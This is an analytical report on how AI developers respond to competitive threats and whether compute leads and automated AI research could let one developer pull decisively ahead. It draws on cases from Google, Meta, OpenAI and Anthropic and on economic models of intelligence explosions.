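The 57% doesn't apply directly to AI, though. When a hard disk maker brought out a new drive, it was still selling hard disks, often to people who might have bought the old ones. The difference between old and new profits would be far larger for transformative AI, so cannibalisation should matter less. The estimate also depends on the model's assumptions about how managers weigh future profits. If some managers were slow out of habit, the model could wrongly attribute part of that delay to a rational wish to protect old sales.

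### Newspapers, bookshops and phone companies

Clark Gilbert's *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia* (2005) examined habit directly, in a qualitative study of how newspapers responded to digital media. (He is not the Gilbert who wrote with Newbery.) The paper distinguishes two ways an incumbent can fail to adapt. In resource rigidity, it doesn't change what it invests in. In routine rigidity, it invests in the new technology but doesn't change how it works.

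According to *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*, a digest of later research from ESCP business school, Gilbert found that managers overcame resource rigidity (a failure to change what they invest in) if, and only if, they saw the new technology as a threat. But the same perception made their old routines even more rigid. For instance, a newspaper that felt threatened might pay for a large website and then have its print editors fill it with the next morning's paper. Gilbert thought a separate unit could avoid this, because its staff could treat digital media as an opportunity while the parent company kept funding it out of fear.

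AI companies could make the same mistake. A threatened company can order chips within weeks, but it needs longer to change which experiments its researchers run, who approves a release and how many sales a new product is allowed to take from an old one. If it keeps its old routines, it could have a large compute budget and still build weaker models than its rivals, so spending is a poor measure of how well a company has responded to a threat.

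Later evidence only partly supports Gilbert. König, Graf-Vlachy and Schöberl (2021), in *Opportunity/Threat Perception and Inertia in Response to Discontinuous Change*, followed companies in German bookselling and European mobile telecoms over a long period. They found that a single scale from threat to opportunity couldn't explain the companies' behavior. They replaced it with two scales, one for whether managers expected a gain or a loss and one for how much control managers felt they had.

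Managers who expected a loss released money for the new technology only if they felt a medium amount of control, plausibly because managers who feel helpless see no point in investing and those who feel fully in control see no urgency. Managers also released money when they expected a large enough gain and felt in control. FORRT's *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia*, an entry in an online record of attempts to repeat published studies, lists the outcome as mixed.

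These results weaken the claim that threatened firms invest more. If the prospect of a gain can prompt as much investment as the fear of a loss, a newcomer such as OpenAI or Anthropic can invest heavily without having an old business to defend. An incumbent may also invest heavily because its managers expect AI to be very profitable, rather than because they feel threatened. A company that is certain it will lose might invest less than one that is moderately worried.

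König and colleagues support Gilbert's advice about separate units. The new ventures in their study developed their own identity and a sense of freedom, which made their managers feel more in control and more hopeful about the new technology, and they then experimented more. An incumbent that gives its AI lab similar independence might therefore escape some of its old routines, as long as it keeps paying for the lab's chips.

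## How have AI developers responded to perceived threats?

AI developers that felt threatened have usually moved staff and hurried releases within weeks, but they took longer to build much better models. Google took the ECI record 27 months after its alarm over ChatGPT. Meta took a year after releasing its weak Llama 4 models to halve its distance from the record. OpenAI responded to Google within the month in December 2025, but with a model it had already built. OpenAI and Anthropic were founded partly out of a different fear, of what others would do with AI, and they have since held the record far more often than the older companies.

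### What Google held back

Google had a capable chatbot well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, started it around 2018 as a side project, later known as Meena. According to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, his team wanted to let outsiders try it, as OpenAI had done in a limited way with its early language model GPT-2. Google's leaders refused, saying the chatbot fell short of the company's principles on safety and fairness.

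Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the Transformer, then joined the project. The team gave the chatbot more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA. Shazeer and De Freitas tried to get it into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month, and asked for a public demonstration. Executives allowed only internal experiments. Both men left in late 2021 to start their own chatbot company, although Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had personally asked them to stay.

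This looks like the replacement effect. Search advertising brought in most of Alphabet's revenue of nearly $283 billion in 2022, and a chatbot that answers questions directly gives people less reason to click on advertisements. But executives also worried about the company's reputation. Microsoft had withdrawn a chatbot called Tay in 2016 after users goaded it into supporting Hitler, and Google had faced public disputes over its AI work. A Google spokesman said there was a big gap between a research prototype and a product that people could safely use every day.

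Meta's behaviour suggests reputation was at least part of the reason. Meta had no search engine to protect, but BlenderBot, the chatbot it released three months before ChatGPT, was also very cautious. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023), Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said BlenderBot was boring because Meta had made it safe. OpenAI had neither an advertising business nor a famous brand to lose, so its willingness to release ChatGPT fits both explanations.

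### The code red of 2022

Google's management declared a "code red" within about three weeks of ChatGPT's release, according to New York Times reporters Grant and Metz, whose story SiliconANGLE (2022) had relayed by December 22. CEO Sundar Pichai upended the work of many groups, and Google reassigned people from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to develop AI products before a conference in May.

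Google executives had been reluctant to release a chatbot partly because they feared it would hurt the search business. Amr Awadallah, who used to work at Google, told Grant and Metz that nobody would click on advertisements if Google gave the perfect answer to every query. Once a rival had released a chatbot, holding back no longer protected Google's advertising, because people could get direct answers elsewhere. The pre-emption effect predicts this change of mind.

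Google also became less strict about what it would release. On February 6, 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT came out, it announced Bard, a chatbot that drew on the LaMDA work. Google said it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, quotes Pichai as saying that Google would probably have launched a chatbot a few months later anyway. If so, the threat sped up the launch by only those few months. But Pichai has a reason to play down the mistake, and Google had spent more than two years turning down chances to release a chatbot.

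In April 2023, Google merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described this as the latest move to keep from falling behind. But in a memo to staff (Google DeepMind, 2023), Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote that they needed to work faster, collaborate more closely and make decisions more simply. He did not mention OpenAI. Google had kept the laboratories apart since it bought DeepMind in 2014 and combined them less than five months after ChatGPT appeared, which suggests that it was responding to a threat, although a merger might have made sense without one.

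The merged laboratory's first Gemini model came out in December 2023, a year after the code red. Google later admitted it had "missed the mark" when Gemini produced inaccurate historical images, and in 2024 the AI answers in Google Search told people to eat rocks. Gemini didn't take the ECI record until March 2025. Google had plenty of chips throughout, so the delay probably had more to do with reorganising the work and the time it takes to develop a model.

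The damage to search that Google feared hasn't shown up in its revenue. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives search revenue of $63.35 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up 12% from a year earlier. Pichai said AI was helping the number of searches grow at its fastest rate in five years. Search might have grown faster if ChatGPT didn't exist, but Google evidently responded to an expected loss while it could still easily afford to.

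### Did Google withdraw in 2026?

By July 2026 Google was behind again. Alberto, who writes a newsletter about AI, argued in *The Actual Reason Why Google “Fell Out” of the AI Race* that Google had left the race on purpose. He calls his argument "informed speculation" and didn't expect Google to confirm it.

OpenAI and Anthropic want coding agents (AI systems that write software) to take over AI research, so that each model helps build a better one. Alberto thinks Hassabis regards this as a detour at best and a dead end at worst. He thinks Hassabis prefers world models, which simulate how the real world behaves, and is steering Google towards them. Google can afford a different approach because its existing business can subsidise AI for years, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic need AI to become a business. Alberto's evidence includes several prominent departures, slow releases and the poor score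 of Gemini Flash 3.6, which Google released on July 21.

If he were right, a secure income could slow a company down even if AI did not threaten its old products, because its leaders would be free to follow their own scientific judgment. That judgment could also be correct, and Google would then be ahead on the route that leads to transformative AI.

Later events count against the claim that Google withdrew. In August, TechCentral described a frantic push inside the company to catch up. On September 30, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, its first proprietary model above the small Flash class in over seven months. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), it matched GPT-6 Astra on a combined index of tests and scored 23 points more than Google's previous model of that class. Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) announced the model's general release on October 13.

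Gemini 4 Carbon followed on October 28 and took first place on a new version of the index, one point ahead of Claude Opus 5.5, though only selected users could try it. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) also ranked it second for coding agents, three points behind Claude, and noted that Google had historically done badly in that area. Google is unlikely to have improved so much within three months if it had given up on coding agents. It had almost certainly begun work on these models before Alberto wrote.

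Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* gives a simpler explanation for the quiet months, that Google skipped Gemini 3.5 Pro to concentrate on Gemini 4. Hassabis may still prefer world models, since Google is rich enough to pursue both directions. But by November Koray Kavukcuoglu was head of DeepMind, and Mint reported that he said Google's AI models were improving themselves.

### Meta after Llama 4

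After Llama 4 failed, Mark Zuckerberg offered researchers large pay packages and put Alexandr Wang, who had run the data company Scale AI, in charge of a new laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Goldman reports that dozens of top OpenAI researchers left for this laboratory or for Thinking Machines, a start-up led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Hiring a competitor's researchers can both strengthen a developer and weaken the competitor.

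Meta presented the new laboratory's first model in *Introducing Muse Spark* on April 8, 2026. Muse Spark still fell well short of the record. In October, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) announced a stronger model and claimed that it led on personal and professional tasks. The claim was partly true. On one test of office work, Artificial Analysis scored Muse Wonder above Gemini 4 Carbon but below Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released eleven days later. On the combined index, the larger Muse Wonder Full was nine points behind Carbon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026).

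By November, Meta was also competing on price. Mint's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model* (2026) described a small model for repetitive work. Meta estimated that it would cost $0.14 per task on the index, compared with $2.39 for its Muse Spark 1.3. Cheap models can earn money, but they don't do much to help a company reach transformative AI first.

It's also unclear how threatened Meta was. Its advertising depends on people looking at Facebook and Instagram, and chatbots don't replace those as directly as they replace a search engine. Zuckerberg may instead have acted because Llama 4 embarrassed him or because he thought AI would be very profitable. Even if a threat prompted the change, the improvement came with new researchers and more chips, so it can't be credited to harder work alone.

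### OpenAI's two alarms

Google's release of Gemini 3 in November 2025 threatened OpenAI, three years after OpenAI had launched ChatGPT. On December 1, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that he was declaring a code red. He moved resources to ChatGPT and postponed other projects, including plans for advertising. Delaying this income was a sacrifice because, as Goldman notes, OpenAI was spending cash quickly and counting on raising another $100 billion.

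Altman also said that OpenAI would release a new reasoning model the following week and that it had already beaten Gemini 3 in internal tests. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 that month and retook the ECI record. The code red can't have produced a model that OpenAI had already tested, though it may have brought the release forward. Someone who looked only at the dates would greatly overestimate how fast a company can improve its models in response to a threat.

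The second alarm came in March 2026, when Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told staff that Anthropic's success with business customers was "a wake-up call". During 2025 OpenAI had announced a video generator, a web browser, a device and shopping features. Simo cancelled what she called side quests, and the company concentrated on coding agents and products for companies instead. Alberto believes that Altman was less worried about revenue than about Anthropic starting to automate its own research, but this too is his interpretation.

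Axios reported in the spring that OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, had rapidly closed the gap with Claude Code. OpenAI must have begun some of that work before March. Six months after the alarm, though, Anthropic was still ahead in software engineering.

A threatened developer can quickly get more compute for its main work, without any new chips, by cancelling side projects, but it can do this only once. If a company uses 20% of its research compute on side projects and moves all of it to its main models, those models get 1.25 times as much compute as before. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, that increase is worth about a month of lead time.

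### Fear of AI in other hands

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. The next year, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit, partly in response to Google's growing strength in AI. The founders had no business to protect, and said they wanted AI to benefit humanity rather than serve corporate interests. In 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which set off Google's code red.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic argues that if powerful and dangerous AI is coming whatever it does, developers who take the danger seriously should be at the frontier rather than leave it to those who don't. Being at the frontier lets it study the most capable systems and influence how other companies behave. It also thought time was short. Alberto quotes its April 2023 claim that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent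 cycles", which would imply that a cautious company that arrived late would have no influence.

Anthropic's argument depends on how much its work speeds up other developers. If its competitors would have moved just as fast without it, its presence adds a careful developer with little downside. But Simo cited Anthropic's success as a reason for OpenAI to drop other projects and concentrate on coding agents, which both companies hope will automate AI research. Anthropic could reply that another company would eventually have put the same pressure on OpenAI, but that pressure might have come later.

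Whatever its effect on safety, fear of others controlling AI brought in two very strong competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic. One or the other held the ECI record on 95% of days between February 2024 and June 2026. This is better evidence that fear helps developers compete than anything Google or Meta did. But both companies also had excellent researchers, and investors backed them because those investors expected to make money. Groups that started with the same worries but failed to build a leading model are also much less visible.

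This kind of fear can also make each developer less likely to be first. If four equally matched developers are racing, each has a 25% chance. If frightened employees leave one of them and start a fifth that is just as good, each developer's chance falls to 20%.

### Old profits and investors' money

Google and Meta could withstand falling behind because people kept using their other products. Google went seven months without a new large model in 2026 while its search revenue grew. OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable businesses to rely on. Axios relayed a report that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had privately questioned whether the company could pay for future compute contracts if revenue didn't grow faster. A company in this position could lose both customers and investors during a long stretch of weak models, so it has more reason to hurry.

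However, Alphabet's profits no longer cover its capital spending. In the third quarter of 2026 it earned an operating profit of $40.6 billion, but ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026) reports capital spending of $51.4 billion and free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion. Its operations therefore brought in about $42.3 billion in cash, enough for 82% of the spending. Much of that spending went on data centres for cloud customers and other products as well as for DeepMind.

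Alphabet made up the difference by issuing $28.7 billion of debt and selling $12.4 billion of shares during the quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* reported that the company still expects to spend $195–205 billion on capital projects in 2026 and significantly more in 2027. Its shares fell sharply after the results, so Alphabet also has to persuade investors that the money is well spent, though it has far more time to do so than OpenAI had in December 2025.

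A company can survive a threat without winning the new market. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026) compares Google with Microsoft, which the iPhone and Android threatened about 15 years ago. Microsoft released its own phones and bought Nokia's handset business for $7.2 billion but still failed in mobile, though it remains extremely profitable. Google did better, partly because it could put Gemini into products that billions of people already used. Regular Gemini users grew from 650 million in October 2025 to a billion a year later.

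### Why the cases are hard to interpret

Three companies and four changes of course are too few to measure the effect of a threat. Managers declare a code red when their company has just fallen behind, and frontier AI companies that fall behind often recover. Some recoveries would therefore have followed a code red even if it had done nothing.

Observers can also easily see a response where there was none. OpenAI released its half-price model GPT-6.1 Terra two days before Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, but PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* presented Terra as OpenAI's answer to Carbon. OpenAI may have been responding to Argon, or it may have already planned the price cut.

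A better test would compare a threatened company that had little compute with a secure one that had a lot. Anthropic and Google are the closest match. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had less compute than Google and no business besides AI, yet by the following summer it was well ahead on the ECI. But Anthropic had also specialised in coding, and Google was not secure by then, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of being threatened from other causes.

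The cases are more useful for judging how much warning a company needs. Google and Meta each took about a year to produce the first model from a reorganised laboratory, and neither model was the best available. If the last steps to transformative AI take only a few months, a company that waits for a rival's breakthrough before reorganising will be too late, unless it already has a comparable unreleased model.

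## Would automated AI research widen the compute leader's lead?

Automated AI research would probably widen the compute leader's lead over a rival that automates at the same time. With twice the compute, the leader might add between a couple of weeks and six months to its existing lead of about three months. Its lead in capability could grow much more than its lead in time. But a smaller developer that automated its research a few months earlier could still reach transformative AI first, especially if progress then became very fast.

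### Where compute enters the loop

A software intelligence explosion depends on a feedback loop in which better methods lead to more capable AI systems, which find further improvements faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this the core feedback loop and points out that it can fail to produce an explosion. Each improvement may make the next one harder to find, or research may run short of something that AI can't supply. In 1965, Good had treated an explosion as certain once machines could design better machines.

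A developer with more inference compute can run more automated AI researchers or let each one think for longer. These researchers also need compute for experiments, because nobody can reliably tell by reasoning alone which changes to a model will work.

Good researchers are scarce and expensive, so a developer with twice as many chips as its rival doesn't necessarily have twice as many of them. Once AI systems can do the research, a developer can use its chips to run AI researchers as well as experiments. Automation could therefore make a compute advantage more useful than it is today.

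### How a steady lead becomes a large gap

If effective compute grows 12-fold every year, a developer with a three-month lead always has about 1.9 times as much effective compute as its rival. If progress accelerates, the same three-month lead puts it further and further ahead.

As a simple illustration, suppose a developer's capability is 1 divided by the number of months left until it reaches transformative AI. A developer that is 12 months away doubles its capability in six months, again in the next three, and again in the next month and a half. The table compares a leader with a rival that is always three months behind.

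| Leader's distance from the finish | Rival's distance | Leader's capability relative to the rival's |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 15 months | 1.25x |
| 6 months | 9 months | 1.5x |
| 3 months | 6 months | 2x |
| 1 month | 4 months | 4x |

The leader still finishes only three months ahead. Acceleration alone doesn't lengthen its lead or make it more likely to win, but it makes the lead more valuable while it lasts. Cunningham and colleagues warn that fairly small differences in developers' technical skill could lead to large differences in their capabilities and power.

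The last row is the least realistic. In its formula, each doubling of capability takes half as long as the one before, so capability becomes infinite at the finish. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that such growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, because the time needed to complete the loop once would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. If a developer always needed a month to train and test a new model, progress could still be faster than exponential, but capability would not become infinite.

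### How much time twice the compute saves

A compute advantage can also lengthen the lead in months if it speeds up the automated research itself. Suppose research speed rises with compute to the power α. If α is 1, twice the compute makes research twice as fast, and if α is 0, it makes no difference. Suppose also that a rival needs 12 months to get from automated research to the finish. A developer with k times as much compute then needs:

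months = 12 / k^α

The table gives the result for a 2x advantage and the time saved with the 1.46x advantage OpenAI had over Anthropic at the end of 2025.

| α | Months needed with 2x the compute | Months saved with 2x | Months saved with 1.46x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10.4 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 8.5 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 3.8 |

The developer with twice the compute would probably also automate its research first. If it did so about three months before the rival, as the earlier formula for lead time implies, it would finish five to nine months ahead.

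A smaller developer can make up for having less compute by automating its research sooner. If α is 0.5 and the smaller developer needs 12 months of automated research, it beats a rival with twice its compute by automating more than three and a half months earlier. If it needs only three months, a head start of just under four weeks is enough. When automated research goes faster, a compute advantage has less time to make a difference, so the result depends more on who started first.

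Nobody has measured α for an AI company. In most of the economic models in this debate, doubling both the AI researchers and the experiments doubles the research effort. Progress may still fall short of doubling because researchers working at the same time sometimes duplicate each other's work, which economists call the "stepping on toes" effect. α would also be lower if the leader used its extra chips to train larger models instead of running more experiments, though it would gain the larger models.

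### Do experiments hold research back?

The main objection to a software intelligence explosion is that automated researchers would run out of compute for experiments. A company might have a million of them waiting for results from the same chips it had before. Even with this shortage, a compute leader would still have an advantage over a rival with equally good automated researchers, because the leader could run more experiments. The shortage would matter much more if the rival had fewer chips but better automated researchers.

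The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity between compute and researchers is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. If it is below 1, they are complements, and adding researchers without adding chips can speed up research only up to a limit.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their 27 observations each cover one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay during this period. If companies can easily replace researchers with compute, they should have responded by using a lot more compute per employee.

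In the first of Whitfill and Wu's two models, the estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labor is 2.58, meaning that compute per employee rose by about 2.6% for every 1% rise in pay relative to the price of compute. On this estimate, a software intelligence explosion is possible as long as ideas don't get harder to find too quickly.

The second model measures compute by the number of experiments a company can run at nearly the size of its largest training runs. Those runs grew so quickly that each near-frontier experiment became more expensive even as compute got cheaper. With this measure, the estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

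The data are too weak to settle which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that the final training runs of released models took only a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute that year. A constant error wouldn't affect the estimates, but the true ratio probably changed over time. This matters most for the second model, because a fixed ratio implies that the companies could always run the same number of near-frontier experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their estimate for that model could be badly wrong.

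Tom Davidson had answered the argument about near-frontier experiments a few months earlier, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He pointed out that over the previous ten years, the largest training runs had grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The world could therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet progress in methods had not slowed. This is strong evidence against an elasticity of zero, but weaker evidence against a milder bottleneck, because companies were also hiring many more researchers.

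### How high is the ceiling?

Davidson was mainly replying to researchers at Epoch AI, who had used a standard economic formula to argue that a shortage of compute would soon stop an explosion. With equal weights on compute and labour, the formula is:

research speed = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ describes how well compute for experiments and research labour, human or AI, can replace each other. When ρ is below 0, research speed has a ceiling, however many AI researchers a company adds. Epoch AI researchers took a value of about −0.4 from a study of American manufacturing, which gives a ceiling of about 6 times today's speed. The ceiling is 32 times at −0.2 and 1,024 times at −0.1.

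Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 times implausible. He argues that a company with unlimited labour could design better experiments, stop the unpromising ones early, run smaller ones and optimise every part of its software. A washing-machine factory has much less scope for this, so estimates from manufacturing probably exaggerate the bottleneck. Those estimates also come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and they measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster.

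He also argues that better software lets a company run more experiments. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given level of capability, the company can run twice as many experiments at that level on the same chips.

Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. Within that range, a shortage of compute would hardly affect the early part of an explosion but could stop it later. He bases this judgement partly on conversations with AI researchers, and concedes that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. If the sceptic is right, abundant automated researchers would help a company much less than Davidson expects.

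The value of ρ could decide a race between a developer with more chips and one with better AI researchers. Suppose the larger developer has 2 units of experiment compute and 20 units of AI labour. The smaller one automated first and has better methods, so it has 1 unit of compute but 100 units of labour. The formula gives these research speeds, relative to today's:

| ρ | Larger developer | Smaller developer | Faster |
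|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3x | 10.0x | Smaller, by 58% |
| −0.2 | 5.5x | 6.0x | Smaller, by 8% |
| −0.4 | 4.9x | 3.9x | Larger, by 25% |

With a value in Davidson's range, the smaller developer does its research faster despite having half the compute. With the value from manufacturing, most of the smaller developer's extra labour is wasted and the compute leader pulls ahead.

New methods may also work better for developers that train larger models. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that recent improvements have favoured large training runs. In the extreme case they describe, better methods help only up to a limit set by training compute, and capability at that limit is proportional to the square of the compute. A developer with twice a rival's training compute would then reach four times the capability, even if both knew the same methods. They don't claim that AI development works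 this way, and companies may have found methods suited to large runs because they were planning large runs.

### When progress keeps speeding up

Automated research will keep accelerating if researchers improve faster than the problems get harder. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, treats these two factors as parameters. Eli Lifland, a member of the group, explained them in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*.

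The first parameter, β (beta), measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 2, a company has to do 100 times as much research in total to make its software ten times as efficient. The second, m, measures how much better the AI becomes at research as its software becomes more efficient. If m is 1, making the software ten times as efficient makes the research effort ten times as large.

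With these values, each tenfold improvement takes about ten times as long as the last, because the company needs 100 times as much research and does it only ten times as fast. If m were 2.5, the company would do research about 316 times as fast, and the next tenfold improvement would take a third as long. In general, progress keeps accelerating if m is greater than β. Otherwise it slows down unless the company adds more chips.

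The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts most weight on research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Faster coding helps less, because a company that can code any experiment instantly still has to wait for chips to run it. Lifland recalled that in the model even unlimited coding labour speeds up progress only about 15-fold. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, so in this model a developer with twice the taste can match one with twice the experiment compute.

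Estimates of m come largely from surveys about how much better a company's best researcher is than its typical one, and from evidence on how quickly AI has passed through the human range in other fields. Estimates of β come from past progress. Both are very uncertain. In December 2025, Lifland thought there was a 30% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year and a 60% chance within three years. He defines superintelligence as AI that is much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks.

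METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that the AI Futures Model's conclusions mostly held when METR simplified the model. A higher β was one of the two changes that delayed automation the most. In METR's version, research output could be 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035 without full automation, if compute and methods keep improving at current rates. A developer might therefore gain a great deal from automation while people still do some of the work.

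Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, modelled what happens after AI has replaced every researcher at a company. They guess that methods would at first improve 2 to 32 times as fast as in recent years, with a median of 8. They estimate that each doubling of research labour would then produce 0.4 to 3.6 doublings of software efficiency. Their median estimate, 1.2, is just enough for progress to keep accelerating.

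They give these probabilities for how much AI progress, measured at recent rates, an explosion would compress:

| Amount of progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

Davidson and Houlden warn against trusting their model's exact numbers. The model conservatively keeps compute constant, but it also assumes that the company never pauses for safety checks or legal advice, and it sets ρ at 0, which means research speed has no ceiling. In his paper on bottlenecks, Davidson gave a 10–40% chance that effective compute would increase 100,000-fold, equivalent to about five years of recent progress, within a year and without new hardware.

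Davidson and Houlden estimate that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, a three-month lead is a 1.8x advantage in effective compute. If three years of progress took one year, the same lead would be a 5.6x advantage on average, and if ten years of progress took one year, it would be more than 300x.

### What the companies report

AI companies have published several measures of how much their own systems help with research. Cunningham and colleagues collected the ones in the table, all of which are self-reported.

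| Measure | Result | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Staff's estimate of how much Claude multiplies their productivity | About 4x in April 2026 | Anthropic |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | Up roughly 8x between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic |
| How often Claude made better research decisions than people did | 64% in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 models | Anthropic |
| Share of research compute spent on running AI for internal coding | Up 100-fold in the six months to July 2026 | OpenAI |

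None of these numbers measures how much faster research has become. Engineers can merge eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries. People may also overestimate how much a tool helps them, and Cunningham and colleagues think the 4x figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4x to 2x. OpenAI's figure doesn't include a starting share, so the share could have risen from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

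Test results are uneven too. According to company reports from 2026, the best models beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but usually failed at complex debugging. The AI Futures Project proposes a more demanding test for coding, which AI would pass if the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to code.

Cunningham and colleagues used the available figures to estimate whether the loop already sustains itself. They multiply three quantities, and acceleration is self-sustaining if the result is more than 1:

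return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × response of the ECI to better methods

The return to research is the rate at which methods improve divided by the rate at which research effort grows. If both have roughly tripled each year, the return is 1. The ECI score rises by about 6.5 points when effective compute grows by a factor of 2.7. Research effort therefore has to grow by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, for each point the score rises.

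To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early coding tools had no clear effect on productivity. If Anthropic's staff are now four times as productive, the gain is about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is roughly 4. This is below the 15% threshold, so they conclude that acceleration is probably not self-sustaining yet.

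The conclusion depends heavily on how fast methods improve. If they improve tenfold a year, as in Epoch AI's later best guess, and research effort still triples, the return to research rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. But 9% is probably too high, because staff exaggerate their gains and their work is only one of the inputs to research. Cunningham and colleagues also think that each extra point now adds more than it used to, which the average doesn't show. In a note on the paper for METR, two of them wrote that they couldn't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

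AI can also speed up research without starting an intelligence explosion. This may already have happened at Anthropic, if METR's guess about the cause of the company's recent speedup is right. Anthropic probably started with less compute than OpenAI, so this would be the closest real example of a smaller developer gaining from earlier automation. However, Anthropic's released models did not pull far ahead of OpenAI's. OpenAI may have been automating its research just as quickly, or Anthropic may not have released its best systems.

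If the loop doesn't sustain itself, progress after automation will still depend on adding chips, which favours a developer with the money to keep buying them. Better models can help earn that money, and Cunningham and colleagues include this slower, revenue-funded loop in their analysis.

Acceleration may also be limited to some kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to improve fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and making software run faster. A developer could gain a large lead in those areas but little or none in work that is harder to check. It might then automate research first without being first to reach transformative AI.

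### One runaway project or many close ones

Long before any company had data on automated research, writers disagreed about whether a single project could outpace the rest of the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute now called MIRI, argued that it could, because he expected a fast, local takeoff in which one AI system improved itself so quickly that nobody else could catch up. Davidson and Houlden quote his 2013 view that an intelligence explosion could last "months or years, or days or seconds".

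In Yudkowsky's view, the first developer whose AI can improve itself well enough wins. More compute helps a developer reach that point sooner, but a developer with less compute and a better idea could reach it first. If takeoff then lasted only days, a rival with twice the compute would have almost no time to use it.

The economist Robin Hanson debated this with Yudkowsky in 2008. Hanson thought growth might be fast, but expected the whole economy to speed up together. Progress in most technologies comes from many small improvements, made by different firms that buy from and copy each other, so one project would have to out-invent everyone else combined to leave them all behind. On this view, a developer with twice the compute or a few months' head start in automation could become very profitable but would not control the field.

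The evidence so far fits Hanson's argument better. Rivals matched OpenAI's first reasoning models within months, and different developers keep setting the ECI record. But his argument relies on ideas spreading between firms. Ideas might spread more slowly when AI systems inside one company make most of the discoveries, since those systems can't take jobs at other firms and can publish only what the company allows.

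Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, also argued for a gradual takeoff in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at research, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already valuable enough for many companies to use. He expected the world economy to double over four years before it first doubled in a single year. If so, several developers would spend a long period partly automating their research at about the same time. A compute leader would have years to benefit from its extra chips, and a smaller developer's head start of two or three months would matter less. But the smaller developer would also have time to raise money and buy chips of its own.

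Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* project, argued in 2019 that a gradual takeoff could still leave one group decisively ahead. He started from Christiano's suggestion that takeoff might resemble the industrial revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. In the industrial age, a country with technology thirty years ahead of its neighbours' could have had an overwhelming military advantage. An equivalent lead would be three years at 10 times the speed and less than four months at 100 times.

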